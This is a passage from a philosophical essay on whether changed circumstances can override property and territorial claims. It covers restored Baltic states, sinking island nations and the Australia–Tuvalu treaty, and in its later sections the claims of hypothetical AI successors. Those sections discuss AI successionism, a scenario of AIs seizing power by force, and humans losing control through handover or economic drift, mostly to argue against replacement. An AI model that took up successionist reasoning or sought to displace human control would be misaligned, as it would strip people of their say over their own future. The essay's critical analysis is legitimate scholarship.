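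Restored governments can also acquire new abilities. In a footnote on reversion, Waldron mentions that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania claimed in 1991 to be restoring a sovereignty that the Soviet Union had unlawfully interrupted in 1940. Their people had depended on Soviet institutions for decades, and the new governments had to set up currencies, armies and much else. This dependence was a reason to help them through the transition, but hardly a reason to leave them under Soviet rule.

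The Baltic cases also point to a stronger objection to simple reversion. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship mainly to people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of others, many of them Soviet-era migrants or their children, were left without it. Someone born in Riga in 1970 to Russian parents had done nothing to deserve this. A returning government must give such people a say, just as the colonial government should have given one to the people it found there. It must do so even if it runs better hospitals than the government it replaced.

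## Peoples losing their territory to the sea: a claim on lawful holders

Kant's exception for desperate strangers gives them only a refuge. If the sea covers a whole country, its citizens will need somewhere to live permanently, and they will also have lost the only place where they could govern themselves. The philosopher Cara Nine argues that existing states may have to give them some territory, even if those states took nothing from them and so have nothing to return. Her argument is the most developed attempt to show that changed circumstances can require holders to give up what they acquired without wrongdoing.

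The countries most often mentioned are Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives. It is uncertain whether they will disappear. The legal scholar Katrina Wyman, in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), cites research suggesting that most coral islands in the central Pacific have changed shape rather than eroded as the sea rose. But an island can become uninhabitable while still above water, for instance if salt water ruins its wells.

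### From self-government to a claim on territory

Nine's argument in "Ecological Refugees, States Borders, and the Lockean Proviso" (2010) concerns territorial rights, which *Territory Lost* (Dietrich and Wündisch 2015) distinguishes from property in land. A landowner may farm a field, lease it and keep others off it. A state with territorial rights may make and enforce laws in an area and control its borders. A village could therefore pass from one state to another without any family losing its house.

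Nine assumes that a people with a right to govern itself keeps that right when its territory disappears. But the people needs territory to exercise the right, and states already claim almost all habitable land. She therefore applies the Lockean proviso to territory as well as property, drawing on Nozick's example of the last waterhole in a desert. She also applies it to what states hold today, so a state cannot reply that there was plenty of land for everyone when it drew its borders. Nine concludes that if states' current holdings leave a people with nowhere to govern itself, states must "downsize".

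Nine's argument does not require anyone to be at fault. She accepts that blame for climate change would give further reasons for compensation, but her argument would also cover a people whose island sank after an earthquake. This makes it a better test of circumstance-sensitivity than a claim against polluters.

Nine limits the claim to peoples that govern themselves, or did so until recently, and have a legitimate claim to continue. A people's lack of territory must also threaten its existence as a self-governing people, so a country that loses a strip of coast would presumably not qualify. A people that meets these conditions is a candidate for new territory but does not yet have a right to a particular place. Nine would look first for uninhabited land that its present state neglects, judged by that state's own cultural standards.

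Her 2012 book, *Global Justice and Territory*, adds that a people must be able to meet minimal standards of justice and must share a conception of justice. Risse, in a review with the same title, finds this too demanding, because a decent society may fall short of full justice and contain groups that disagree about what justice is. Some condition of this kind is still reasonable, since if a dictatorship lost its land, other states would have to save its people but would hardly have to give the dictator a new country.

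The preference for neglected land resembles Vattel's rule that a people may not keep land it fails to cultivate. But Nine lets the holders' own culture determine what counts as neglect, so a hunting people could say that it was using its forest. Dietrich and Wündisch object that this leaves very little land to give away, since land that a state regards as neglected will seldom be of much use to anyone else.

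### Why a new passport may not be enough

Other states could admit the islanders as immigrants. Risse notes that immigration can give people fairer access to the earth's resources without redrawing any borders, and he criticises Nine's book for neglecting it. Wyman defends a legal right of individuals to resettle, though she considers it a second-best response and only a place to start. She prefers a right against states in general to one based on responsibility for emissions, because the islanders could claim it from many more countries and would not have to prove who caused their loss.

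The blogger woolerscottus (2010) argues that the proviso requires only that islanders can resettle in a democracy and vote there, since they can then still take part in self-government, though in a different way. The blogger also points out that territory is harder to share than water. In a drought, everyone can drink a little less, but if every state gave up an equally small piece of land, the islanders would receive a hundred scattered fragments and would have no country in any useful sense.

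The second objection shows that one state, or a few, would have to give up land on behalf of all the others. The first is less convincing. Ten thousand islanders in a country of 25 million would be one person in 2,500. They could vote in every election without ever deciding what language their children's school used. Dietrich and Wündisch compare their loss to that of voters whose polling station had no ballot boxes because of official negligence. The state would have to hold the vote again and could not just pay the voters instead.

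But many peoples, including the Kurds, have no state, and Nine's argument does not give all of them new territory. The islanders differ partly in that they had a state and lost it. Her claim therefore combines a present need with a past entitlement. If justice concerned only present people and resources, it would be harder to explain why the islanders should come before a people that has never governed itself.

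Some arrangements would give the islanders more than a passport but less than a new country. The philosopher Jamie Draper discusses several in *The Falepili Union, Climate Change, and Self-Determination* (Blog of the APA, 2025). A government in exile could represent citizens scattered across the world, but they would live under other countries' laws. Under what Draper calls nested autonomy, the islanders would run many of their own affairs inside another state, much as the Åland Islands do in Finland. The host state would give up some of its powers over an area and keep the rest. This would take less from the host than a transfer of sovereignty, and the constitution could protect the people already living in the area.

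### Making more territory

Kolers (2012), in *Floating Provisos and Sinking Islands*, agrees with Nine that the islanders are entitled to territory but calls her use of the proviso "instructively incorrect". He denies that the amount of territory is fixed. As Dietrich and Wündisch explain, Kolers defines territory roughly as the ratio between the public aims a state achieves and the space it uses to achieve them. Suppose a state needs 1,000 square kilometres to house, feed and educate its people, then learns to do so equally well on 900. On his definition it has created territory, although its land area is unchanged. It could make room for another people on the other 100 square kilometres without giving up any of its aims.

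Kolers also objects to treating the loss of a country as bad luck. He proposes thinking of lost countries as crime scenes, and believes his definition puts the blame on those destroying territory. He would require states to keep making more of it by doing more for justice with less damage to the environment.

Dietrich and Wündisch reply that the definition leads us to blame the wrong states. A poorly organised country that emits very little also achieves few public aims with its land, so it too would count as depriving the world of territory. A heavy polluter could offset the harm it does abroad by managing its own land very efficiently. Kolers could add a rule to exclude both results, but Dietrich and Wündisch think it would be *ad hoc*.

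This criticism is persuasive, and Kolers's definition also revives the better-use argument. If inefficient use weakens a state's claim to its land, a powerful neighbour could announce that it would achieve more public aims with the same valley. That problem remains even though Kolers's measure of good use, justice, is an improvement on Vattel's, which was crops. His point about making room is easier to accept, because a state that can accommodate the islanders without much difficulty has less reason to refuse, whether or not it has been using its land well.

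Dietrich and Wündisch replace the proviso with a duty of compensation. On their account, states whose emissions destroyed the islanders' territory owe them new territory. The duty covers emissions after about 1990, when governments could no longer plead ignorance, except those that people needed for subsistence. This gives islanders a strong claim against heavy emitters, but it would not help the victims of an earthquake. Because the account treats new territory as compensation for a wrong, it also cannot show that changed circumstances alone oblige a blameless state to give anything up.

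Later writers have argued for similar duties on other grounds, or questioned the emphasis on relocation. Angell (2017), in *New territorial rights for sinking island states*, derives a duty to provide territory from the commitments of nationalists, whom one might expect to resist it. Stilz (2024), in *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice*, bases what threatened peoples are owed on their status as equal common possessors of the earth. She departs from proposals that treat relocation as the main solution. This correction is useful because a people can claim someone else's land only if it has no alternative, and a sea wall or deep cuts in emissions may provide one.

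### When the claimant's own side used too much

The islanders did very little to cause their predicament, whereas Truccone-Borgogno considers a claim by people whose predecessors caused the shortage. In the emissions example, the first industrialised generation uses twice its fair share of 50 units, so the last developing generation loses its right to half its own share, although it has done nothing wrong.

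The industrialised group's overuse does not defeat its claim, because the claim rests on need. The last generation needs 25 units to live decently, whatever its great-grandparents did. Truccone-Borgogno relies here on Waldron's third waterhole scenario, in which the intruders' own wrongdoing left them stranded. He adds that the shortage also results from the innocent actions of others, who could have used less.

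This last point is weak. If the first industrialised generation had kept to 50 units, 100 would have remained for the final two groups, which is what they were due. Its overuse caused the whole shortfall, and the developing countries did not contribute to it by using their own share. The better reason is that the people in need are not the ones who used too much.

The generation in between, by contrast, could prevent the conflict without giving up anything it needs. In Truccone-Borgogno's example, its industrialised members defend using 50 units on the grounds that this is their fair share, that they have already halved their predecessors' consumption and that deeper cuts would threaten their life plans. But they know about the earlier overuse and need only 25. If they used only that much, 75 units would remain, enough for the last developing generation to have its full 50 and the last industrialised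 generation to have the 25 it needs, so nobody's right would lapse. The middle generation therefore cannot cite the conflict as a reason for its grandchildren to receive part of someone else's share.

Truccone-Borgogno considers the objection that industrialised countries could meet their needs without fossil fuels, and cites research suggesting that 139 countries could technically do so by 2050. He replies that this may not be politically likely. That is a good answer for people who were born too late to build fossil-free power stations and have to live with the energy system they inherit, but a bad one for a government that could build them and decides against it, because that government still has an alternative.

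Even where the claim succeeds, the industrialised group may owe compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developing group loses £2 billion in income for each unit it gives up. If it gives up 25 units, it loses £50 billion, and the industrialised group should compensate it as far as it can while still meeting its own basic needs. If the industrialised group could instead buy clean energy to replace the 25 units for £30 billion, it should do that and let the developing group keep them. Inherited wealth can therefore defeat a claim of need if it can buy what the claimant lacks.

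Truccone-Borgogno also allows that past overuse may affect the terms of sharing. If 60 units were left, both groups could meet their needs with 10 to spare. The developing group has the better claim to those 10, since it is already giving up part of its share. If clean energy later made the emissions unnecessary, the developing group's right to its full share could revive, so the supersession would be dormant.

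### The treaty between Australia and Tuvalu

No state has ceded territory to a sinking country. In 2009 the president of the Maldives proposed saving tourism revenue to buy land abroad, and Wyman notes that even he did not claim a right to the land. The closest thing to a working arrangement is the Falepili Union, a treaty that Australia and Tuvalu signed in November 2023. *Fale pili* is a Tuvaluan expression for looking after a neighbour as if they were family.

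The treaty created a visa that lets Tuvaluans live, work and study in Australia indefinitely and gives them access to education, health care, and key family and income support on arrival. *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026) explains that applicants need no previous connection with Australia and do not have to show that climate change is making them move. There is no upper age limit. Australia offers up to 280 of these visas a year and chooses applicants by ballot.

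The first ballot opened in June 2025, and 8,750 people registered in a country of about 11,000, or about 31 for each visa. This doesn't mean that most Tuvaluans want to leave, since registration cost only A$25 and winners may keep a visa without using it. Devpolicy Blog finds no empirical evidence that climate change is yet a significant driver of migration from Tuvalu. Australia has again allocated up to 280 places for 2026–27 and began drawing names on 9 June 2026, according to Legit.ng's *Australia Announces Country Whose Citizens Can Apply for Permanent Residency Visa Treaty*. It also opened a chancery in Tuvalu that month, as Tawanakoro (2026) reports in *Australia opens green chancery in Tuvalu as ties deepen under Falepili Union*.

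At 280 people a year, moving 11,000 would take about 39 years, ignoring births, deaths and returns. That pace suits people who want to keep their options open but would be far too slow if the islands suddenly became uninhabitable. The treaty also recognises that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite rising seas, but it provides no land on which Tuvalu could exercise that sovereignty. Draper concludes that the treaty protects individuals but does little for Tuvaluans' collective right to govern themselves.

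Tuvalu also accepted, under Article 4, that it must agree with Australia any security or defence arrangement it makes with another state. Australia in turn promises to help Tuvalu, on request, after a disaster or an armed attack, so Tuvalu did not accept the restriction only in exchange for the visas. But if Tuvaluans have a right to enter a safe country when theirs becomes uninhabitable, no country may make their entry conditional on concessions from their government, just as Nozick's owner of the last water in the desert may not charge what he likes for it.

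The treaty's great advantage is that both sides agreed to it. Australia did not have to concede that it owed anyone territory, and Tuvaluans who want to stay in Tuvalu can do so. But agreement becomes a less reliable sign of fairness as the danger grows, because people about to lose their homes are in a poor position to refuse bad terms.

### Which state should give up land?

A people whose only country has become uninhabitable has about as strong a claim to new territory as anyone could have against blameless holders, because it needs somewhere safe at once and has no home to return to. Tuvalu covers only about 26 square kilometres, so most states could give up a much larger area and still have enough land. But few states could meet a claim on behalf of all of Bangladesh, with some 170 million people, without endangering their own people.

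A state may have plenty of land left after ceding some, while the people who live on the ceded land lose a great deal. Those who stay may become a minority under a government they did not choose, and those who leave lose their homes. Any claim must therefore leave both the state and these residents with enough. This is a strong reason to prefer empty land or nested autonomy, and to make states that give up no land compensate those that do.

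Even then, somebody has to choose the place. In an invented example, an island people needs 30 square kilometres and three states could provide it.

| State | Total land | Land it neglects | Share of harmful emissions | Lowest price a local community would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 km² | 40,000 km² | 5% | £3 billion |
| B | 30,000 km² | None | 90% | £9 billion |
| C | 200,000 km² | None | 5% | £1 billion |

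Nine's preference for neglected land points to A, which did little to cause the problem. If those most responsible must give up land themselves, the land has to come from B, which is small and crowded. If they need only pay, the land can come from C, where suitable land is cheapest, and B would pay £900 million of the cost.

Dietrich and Wündisch propose an auction to find territory for the islanders. Communities would vote on whether to offer their area and at what price, and the islanders would get the cheapest area that was large enough and suited their way of life. Polluting states would pay. If only communities in those states can take part, the land comes from the polluters. If the auction is open to all, a state that did little harm may lose territory against its government's wishes. They think this is justified only if local residents or landowners have the right to transfer territory,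 which many states would deny. If no community makes an offer, the fund that runs the auction must choose a place together with the islanders' representatives and the communities concerned, so some people might have to give up land they never offered.

In Waldron's waterhole example, the drought leaves only one group with water within reach, so that group must share. Rising seas do not single out one state in this way. State A can say that B is to blame, B that A has more room, and C that it did nothing to cause the loss. Each may be right, but if all were excused, the islanders would be left with nothing. So all the states must cooperate in choosing a piece of land fairly before any one of them owes the islanders that land. The islanders cannot simply claim a stretch of coast, because they would be judging their own case. But if their homes flood before the states agree, they may go to the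 nearest safe country, and it must let them in.

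## Humanity's holdings and AI successors

The islanders can ask other states for land because they are people who will have nowhere to live. Some AI systems might one day make a similar request if they had moral standing, meaning that what happened to them mattered for their own sake. They would need electricity and computers, and humans own practically all of both. Waldron and his critics do not appear to have applied the supersession thesis to humanity as a whole, and the people who want AI to replace humanity do not seem to rely on it. This section therefore builds the argument about AI successors from Waldron's premises, and he has not endorsed the results. It also assumes that an AI system can have moral standing, which nobody has yet shown.

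### What successionists want

In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The article describes AI successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of value that humans could never dream of.

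His written definition, in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, is more exact. A worthy successor would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and consequently in moral value. His podcast has a series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", so he seems to be making a claim about entitlement as well as a prediction. According to the summary of the episode with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse future, not to lose our species.

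Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides how many other people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace our species. These people reject AI successors only because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, for example uploaded minds. The difference matters less for entitlement than it may seem, because someone who uploads his mind can keep his house and savings but gains no right to the houses of people who would rather stay as they are.

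Faggella suggests that something better could take humanity's place. This is the better-use argument, with consciousness instead of crops. It is not an argument from supersession, which would say that humanity's claims used to be good and that changed circumstances have weakened them. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more well-being out of any resource than humans do that a utilitarian would have to feed it everything, including us. He thought this conclusion absurd and meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, but Faggella, with his question, invites people to accept it.

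Faggella's definition also makes his successor unlikely to be in F's position in the drought. F's claim rests on desperate need, whereas a worthy successor is better at surviving than all of humanity. The more capable an AI is, the more ways it has to meet its needs without taking anything from humans, and the weaker its claim of need. A successionist who wanted to use Waldron's premise would have to argue for a needy AI, which would lack much of what was supposed to make it worthy.

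### What humanity holds

Humanity's holdings are divided among some eight billion people and their companies and states, which hold different things on different terms, and many hold very little. It helps to separate resources that nobody has claimed from land and goods in use, and both of these from control over humanity's own future and survival.

Most of the matter and energy that an advanced AI might want is still unclaimed. The earth catches less than one part in two billion of the light that leaves the sun, so AIs could use nearly all of it without reducing the sunlight that reaches us. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim the moon or any other celestial body as its territory. No human community has built its way of life around the asteroid belt. Humanity has no existing entitlement to these resources that a change of circumstances could supersede, though it may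 hope to use them one day.

A dispute over other stars would concern first acquisition, and the Lockean proviso would bind both sides. Humans could not reserve the galaxy by announcing that their descendants might want it, any more than Castile and Portugal could divide the world by papal decree. But AIs that reached other stars first could not take everything there and leave humans nothing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes as likely a future in which people survive with as high a quality of life as fairly meagre resources allow, while humanity gets only a tiny part of the "cosmic endowment", meaning everything within reach in the universe. Humans could object that this division was unfair, but not that anyone had stolen from them.

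Land and goods in use are different, because people depend on their homes, farms and power stations. If an AI with moral standing needed some of these, it would have to say whose. The obvious first candidate is the company that made it and owns the machines it runs on. Like G in the drought, the company is the nearest holder, and it also caused the need. Kant held that parents bring a child into the world without its consent, and so must make the child content with its condition as far as they can. A company that creates a being with needs has a similar obligation, and should meet it before anyone asks a family in Lagos to use less electricity.

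Survival is not a resource that people can divide fairly. An AI could use the atoms in a human body for something else, but a person's body is not part of the common stock. Waldron's rationing scheme exists to keep everyone at the waterhole alive, including its first owners, so it would not permit killing the members of G to make the water go further.

Control is harder to classify. Humans have a strong claim to run their own affairs, but this does not entitle them to rule forever over other beings with moral standing without giving them a say. AIs that lived permanently under human laws could make much the same complaint as the Russian speakers of Riga. Yet control is difficult to share. G can share its spare water and keep the rest, but a group that becomes a minority may lose every vote. A constitution could reserve some decisions for humans, on the model of the Åland Islands, but it would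 protect humans only as long as the AIs respected it.

### Why the thesis seems to protect humans

In the cases Waldron discusses, supersession favors the current holders of something over people who want it back. Using it against humanity would instead count against the current holders. Humans possess the earth and are not asking anyone to return it, so they have no claim to restitution that could lapse. AIs have never owned the earth, so they have nothing to reclaim.

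It also does not matter much whether humanity acquired its holdings justly. If it did, there is no injustice to supersede, and if it did not, supersession would tend to make the holdings legitimate because billions of people now depend on them. Where an old wrong still calls for restitution, it is owed to the descendants of the people who lost the land. For example, an AI that seized a sheep farm because the Crown had cheated Ngāi Tahu out of the land would be robbing the tribe again. If animals can have rights to their habitat, they may be owed some restitution too.

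At present, the facts that protect occupants are facts about humans. Humans live here, need food and water every day, are attached to particular places, and have nowhere else to go. The last is even truer of humanity than of New Zealanders. Waldron notes that the British homeland of his ancestors is about as far from New Zealand as a place on earth can be, but humanity has no other homeland to return to. An AI might run wherever there is power and a way to keep the machines cool, and it could move there as a file. Mars would kill an unprotected person in minutes, while the main difficulty for a machine there would be getting supplies.

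This inversion argument refutes the claim that the supersession thesis, as Waldron states it, gives AIs a title to what humans hold. It does not refute an argument from circumstance-sensitivity, the premise behind the thesis, because a drought can limit G's rights even though G has wronged nobody. It also leaves out a way AIs could acquire a grievance of their own. If systems with moral standing had worked for humans for years without pay or any chance to refuse, humans would have taken something from them. Nobody can return labour, so the AIs' claim would be for compensation, which supersession leaves in place.

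The protection also belongs to whoever is in possession, and that can change. Suppose that AIs took over by force in 2050, and that by 2150 billions of AI minds depended on power stations built over former cities, while a few million surviving humans on the margins wanted the land back. By then the AIs would be the ones who occupied the land, needed it and were attached to it, and humanity's claim might lapse, although this would not excuse the takeover. Waldron accepts this consequence for ethnic cleansing, and he could hardly reject it here if the AIs had standing.

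A dispossessed tribe may still receive money and an apology after supersession has ended its claim to the land. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to receive either. People who think supersession makes it urgent to stop an injustice early therefore have more reason to worry about human extinction than about any other taking.

### When the newcomers are in need

The best case for AI successors starts from Waldron's description of his own outlook and does not rely on their superiority. On that outlook, justice should attend to the needs and deserts of "whoever happens to be in a given territory", however they or their ancestors got there. Waldron was writing about human beings, but he also dismisses claims based on prehistoric first occupancy as absurd. A pākehā farmer who relies on this reasoning against a Māori title cannot consistently reject a needy AI's claim on the ground that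 humans were here first.

The facts that protect human occupants might also become true of AIs. An AI could live among people who know it, have projects that depend on a particular place, and be unable to move because no other machines can run it. If it had the kind of mind that gives humans their claims, it is hard to see why running on silicon should matter. People who argue for the legal autonomy of AIs often compare them with children, who grow up to be independent and sometimes powerful without having to serve their parents' interests.

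AIs would even have one advantage over the colonists Kant criticised for choosing to come. An AI starts out near humans because they made it there, so they can hardly send it home.

Suppose a community of AIs runs on computers outside a town, and a storm destroys the power line that supplies them. The only other source within reach is the town's dam. The townspeople need half of its output for their homes, hospital and pumps, and use the other half to heat outdoor swimming pools. Without power, the AIs will permanently cease to exist. If each AI matters as much as a person does, the town should turn off the heating and give them that power. Someone who agrees with Waldron that G must open its waterhole could avoid this conclusion only by denying that the AIs have the same standing as F's members, or by finding some other relevant difference.

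An AI's need may take much less to meet than a human's. A thirsty child cannot wait for the rains to return. But if the town could save the AIs to a disk and restart them when an engineer had repaired the line, they would need only the disk and a reliable promise to restart them by a set date. The date matters because a mind that never runs again might as well be dead. The need that can override a holder's ordinary rights would then be quite small. An AI that wants to run at full speed and carry out its plans is claiming a fair share of resources. Need alone does not support that claim, which also requires Waldron's wider view about people who find themselves side by side.

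An AI might also be much easier to copy than a person. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He thinks many instances of one model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This also makes it unclear how many claims there are, because a million instances of one model might be a million claimants or only one.

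If every copy of an AI is entitled to an equal share, AIs can easily exploit the rule by copying themselves. Suppose that eight billion humans and two billion AIs divide some resource equally, so humans get 80 per cent. If each AI then makes nine copies of itself, there are 20 billion AIs, and humans are entitled to less than 29 per cent, although nobody has taken anything from them. The colonists who invited 900 more settlers gained land from their hosts in the same way.

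The copies did not choose to exist, so it would be wrong to punish them for it, just as it would be wrong to let the raiders' infants die of thirst. The AIs that chose to make them can fairly be asked to support them out of their own shares. Humans would then keep their 80 per cent, and each AI, old or new, would have a tenth of an original AI share. This works as long as a tenth is enough to live on. If it isn't, the copies would have a claim of need against anyone with something to spare, including humans, which is a good reason to limit copying in advance. The limit should apply to companies too, since they can start copies just as easily.

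Even at its strongest, then, the argument from need supports a duty to share what humans can spare, but it does not support replacing them. Like the waterholes example, it also does not settle the hardest case, in which there is not enough for every human and every AI to live.

### Neighbours with different values

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns AIs that want things humans consider worthless, not AIs in need. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, points out that this example combines two worries. One is that AIs will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain enough power for their values, instead of ours, to determine the future. Ordinary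 morality and law give strong grounds for objecting to killing and stealing, but Carlsmith finds it much less clear what grounds they give for objecting to somebody with strange values who becomes influential without doing either.

Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips to show that merely disliking what people do with their own resources does not entitle anyone to take those resources away. The sect's members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend their own money on paperclips, and the richer ones own warehouses of them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Carlsmith stresses that he is not predicting that misaligned AIs would behave like this.

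The same principle protects humans from an AI that thinks it could make better use of the earth. Carlsmith imagines a human who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering and very little happiness, and has the power to take it over. He thinks this person should mostly leave the civilisation alone, even if they like fun far more than paperclips. By the same reasoning, a successor with richer experiences than ours should leave human civilisation alone, even if it finds our pursuits as pointless as we find a warehouse of paperclips. This argument from ethics and justice is a better reply to Faggella than insisting that no AI could ever be more valuable than a human, because it would hold even if one could.

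Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross boundaries of this kind, such as by entering a home to stop child abuse or a country to stop genocide. An AI might point to factory farming and argue that humans have lost the right to be left alone. If animals matter as much as many philosophers think, it would have a serious case for closing the farms. But the exception covers only what is necessary to stop the harm, so it would not permit the AI to keep the farmland afterwards, let alone take the cities. The intervention would also rest on the wrong done to the animals and would not need supersession.

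Respecting boundaries also requires knowing where they are, and Carlsmith admits that it is often unclear when a thing becomes someone's. He asks whether one may tax rich paperclippers to help poor staple-maximisers, but claims no settled answer. He says that humans should help beings with different values, on those beings' own terms, when doing so requires little sacrifice. That principle applies to the town with the heated pools, but it gives little guidance about unclaimed stars, where there are no boundaries yet and where most of the disagreement over whose values should prevail would occur.

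### Property rights as protection

Respect for boundaries restrains only those who care about boundaries. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) offers a reason for AIs to leave human property alone even if they care nothing for humans. If AIs could own property, they would have something to lose from the collapse of the system that protects it. An AI that joined in expropriating humans would have to worry that other AIs might do the same to it. It would also find less to buy, because nobody works or invests much when others may seize the proceeds.

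The other 49 states could take everything in Alaska, which Assadi values at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They have the votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't take it is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. He argues that the same logic would protect humans who had become pure rentiers, living off what they own because nobody needs their labour.

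In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal. As Assadi points out, their version assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, so it would be weaker if machines came to do everything more cheaply than people. Assadi also thinks that property rights for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to align them, because an AI free to keep its wages would repay the company's training costs only if it wanted to.

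These arguments from prudence explain why AIs might not take what humans have, but not why taking it would be wrong. Assadi himself accepts that a single AI powerful enough to overwhelm everyone would have no instrumental reason to hold back, since no other agents would be left to draw lessons from what it did. But an argument from prudence might still restrain an AI that cares only about paperclips, where an argument from justice would fail.

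The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Assadi argues that the removal of the Cherokee under President Andrew Jackson hurt Americans because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars grew worse. That may be true, but white Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, including former Cherokee land, because they knew they were not in the group being expropriated. Britain's treatment of Māori land did not make sheep farmers fear for their own titles either. An expropriation frightens other owners much less when its victims form a distinct group, and humans are about as distinct from AIs as any group could be.

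Assadi expects the line between humans and AIs to blur, because different kinds of AI will enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen it, much as slavery has united slaves against everyone who was free. How much this blurring helps depends on how fast AI develops. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without additional chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. But Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that people in many San Francisco circles discuss AI that builds its own successors as perhaps a few months away.

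The prudential argument also fits awkwardly with the license reading of supersession, because the argument works only if owners can count on keeping what they have. If any change of circumstances could justify a new taking, AIs and humans would have to keep checking whether their titles were still valid. A duty to share in rare emergencies does not create this insecurity, and most legal systems combine secure property with taxes and compulsory purchase.

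### Losing control without losing property

Humans could keep all their property and still lose control of the future. Teslo describes "handover", in which humans would live comfortably while an AI they trusted decided where civilisation went. She finds this hope alarmingly common among people who want humanity to survive. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends something close to it, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would turn out much better than leaving those decisions to humans.

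That argument is about outcomes, and it has the same gap as the claim that colonists governed better. Superior judgement is a good reason to ask for someone's advice, and perhaps to appoint them, but it does not authorise them to appoint themselves. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. If a company or a government handed over control, it would be giving away something that also belonged to everyone else. Even a worldwide vote could not settle the matter for people born later, unless they could take control back.

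Humans might find it difficult to take power back from AIs. After fifty years of AI government, people would depend on services that no human government could provide. As with colonial governments, that dependence would be a reason to transfer power gradually, not to keep it. But a gradual transfer would be little help if nobody still knew how to run the power grid.

Humans could also lose influence through ordinary commerce. Suppose AIs own 1 per cent of all wealth and their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, while human wealth grows by 2 per cent. After thirty years humans would be about 80 per cent richer, but would own only about 43 per cent of the total. Twenty years later they would own about 3 per cent. The landed aristocracies of Europe went through something like this during industrialisation, when many families stayed rich while their class lost power.

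Nobody would have taken anything in this example, so Nozick's theory would give little ground for objection. It would protect an AI's honestly earned fortune as much as a human's. If human wealth failed to grow, or if a few people owned most of it, many humans might be unable to afford food or energy even though both were plentiful. They would then be in the position of the thirsty group, with a claim on what the AIs could spare. They could not make that claim while also holding that need never overrides property rights.

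## What a justified new taking would have to show

People who agree that need can override property rights, for AIs as well as for humans, still have to say when it does and how much it allows. The answers differ across the six cases. In the table, the waterhole case is Waldron's blameless owner in the drought.

| Case | Present holder | How the holder got it | What changed | Who claims it | Result |
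|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterholes | Group G | Took it first and wronged nobody | The other waterholes within reach dried up | Thirsty neighbours, F | Duty to share |
| Māori land | The Crown and private owners | Unfair Crown purchases and war | The population grew, and the settlers' descendants have nowhere else to go | Tribes such as Ngāi Tahu | Refused return, at least of homes and small farms |
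| Israeli settlements | Settlers | Seizure since 1967, on Waldron's account | Nothing that counts yet, since the settlers can live in Israel | Palestinians who lost the land | None of the three: the land should go back |
| Better use | Hunting peoples | Were there first | Colonists arrived who would farm the land | The colonists | New taking, without justification |
| Rising seas | Existing states | Without wrongdoing, for the sake of argument | Another people's country became uninhabitable | That people | Duty to share, which may mean ceding land |
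| AI successors | Humans | Some justly, some not | AIs with moral standing and needs came to exist | The AIs, or people acting for them | At most a duty to share |

In all six cases somebody argues that present conditions affect who may hold a resource. In New Zealand this argument protects people who hold land that others want back. In the cases of drought and rising seas it counts against holders who have wronged nobody. The hunters whose forests the colonists wanted had wronged nobody either, but they had no duty to give up their land, because the colonists had not shown that they would die without it. How a holder acquired something matters a great deal when the previous owner wants it back, but much less when a stranger needs it.

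Territory is harder to share than water, so a state with a duty to make room for another people may have to lose part of its land. If it refuses and someone enforces the duty, that is a new taking.

### Losing a claim and losing land

American courts have used an argument much like supersession to refuse a return. In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation bought, on the open market, several parcels of land in Sherrill, New York, that had once been part of its reservation. The tribe had last possessed them in 1805. It argued that they were under its sovereignty again, so the city could not tax them. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). It pointed out that New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, that almost everyone who lived there was non-Indian, and that the tribe had waited a very long time before asking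 a court to restore its authority. The Court relied partly on laches, the doctrine that people who delay unreasonably may lose a remedy they would otherwise have had.

The decision transferred no land. The Oneida still owned the parcels but had to pay property tax on them like their neighbours. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the tribe was only defending itself against a tax, not trying to evict anybody. He was right that barring a claim can harm the claimant. But the city gained no power over the Oneida's land beyond what it has over any owner who fails to pay.

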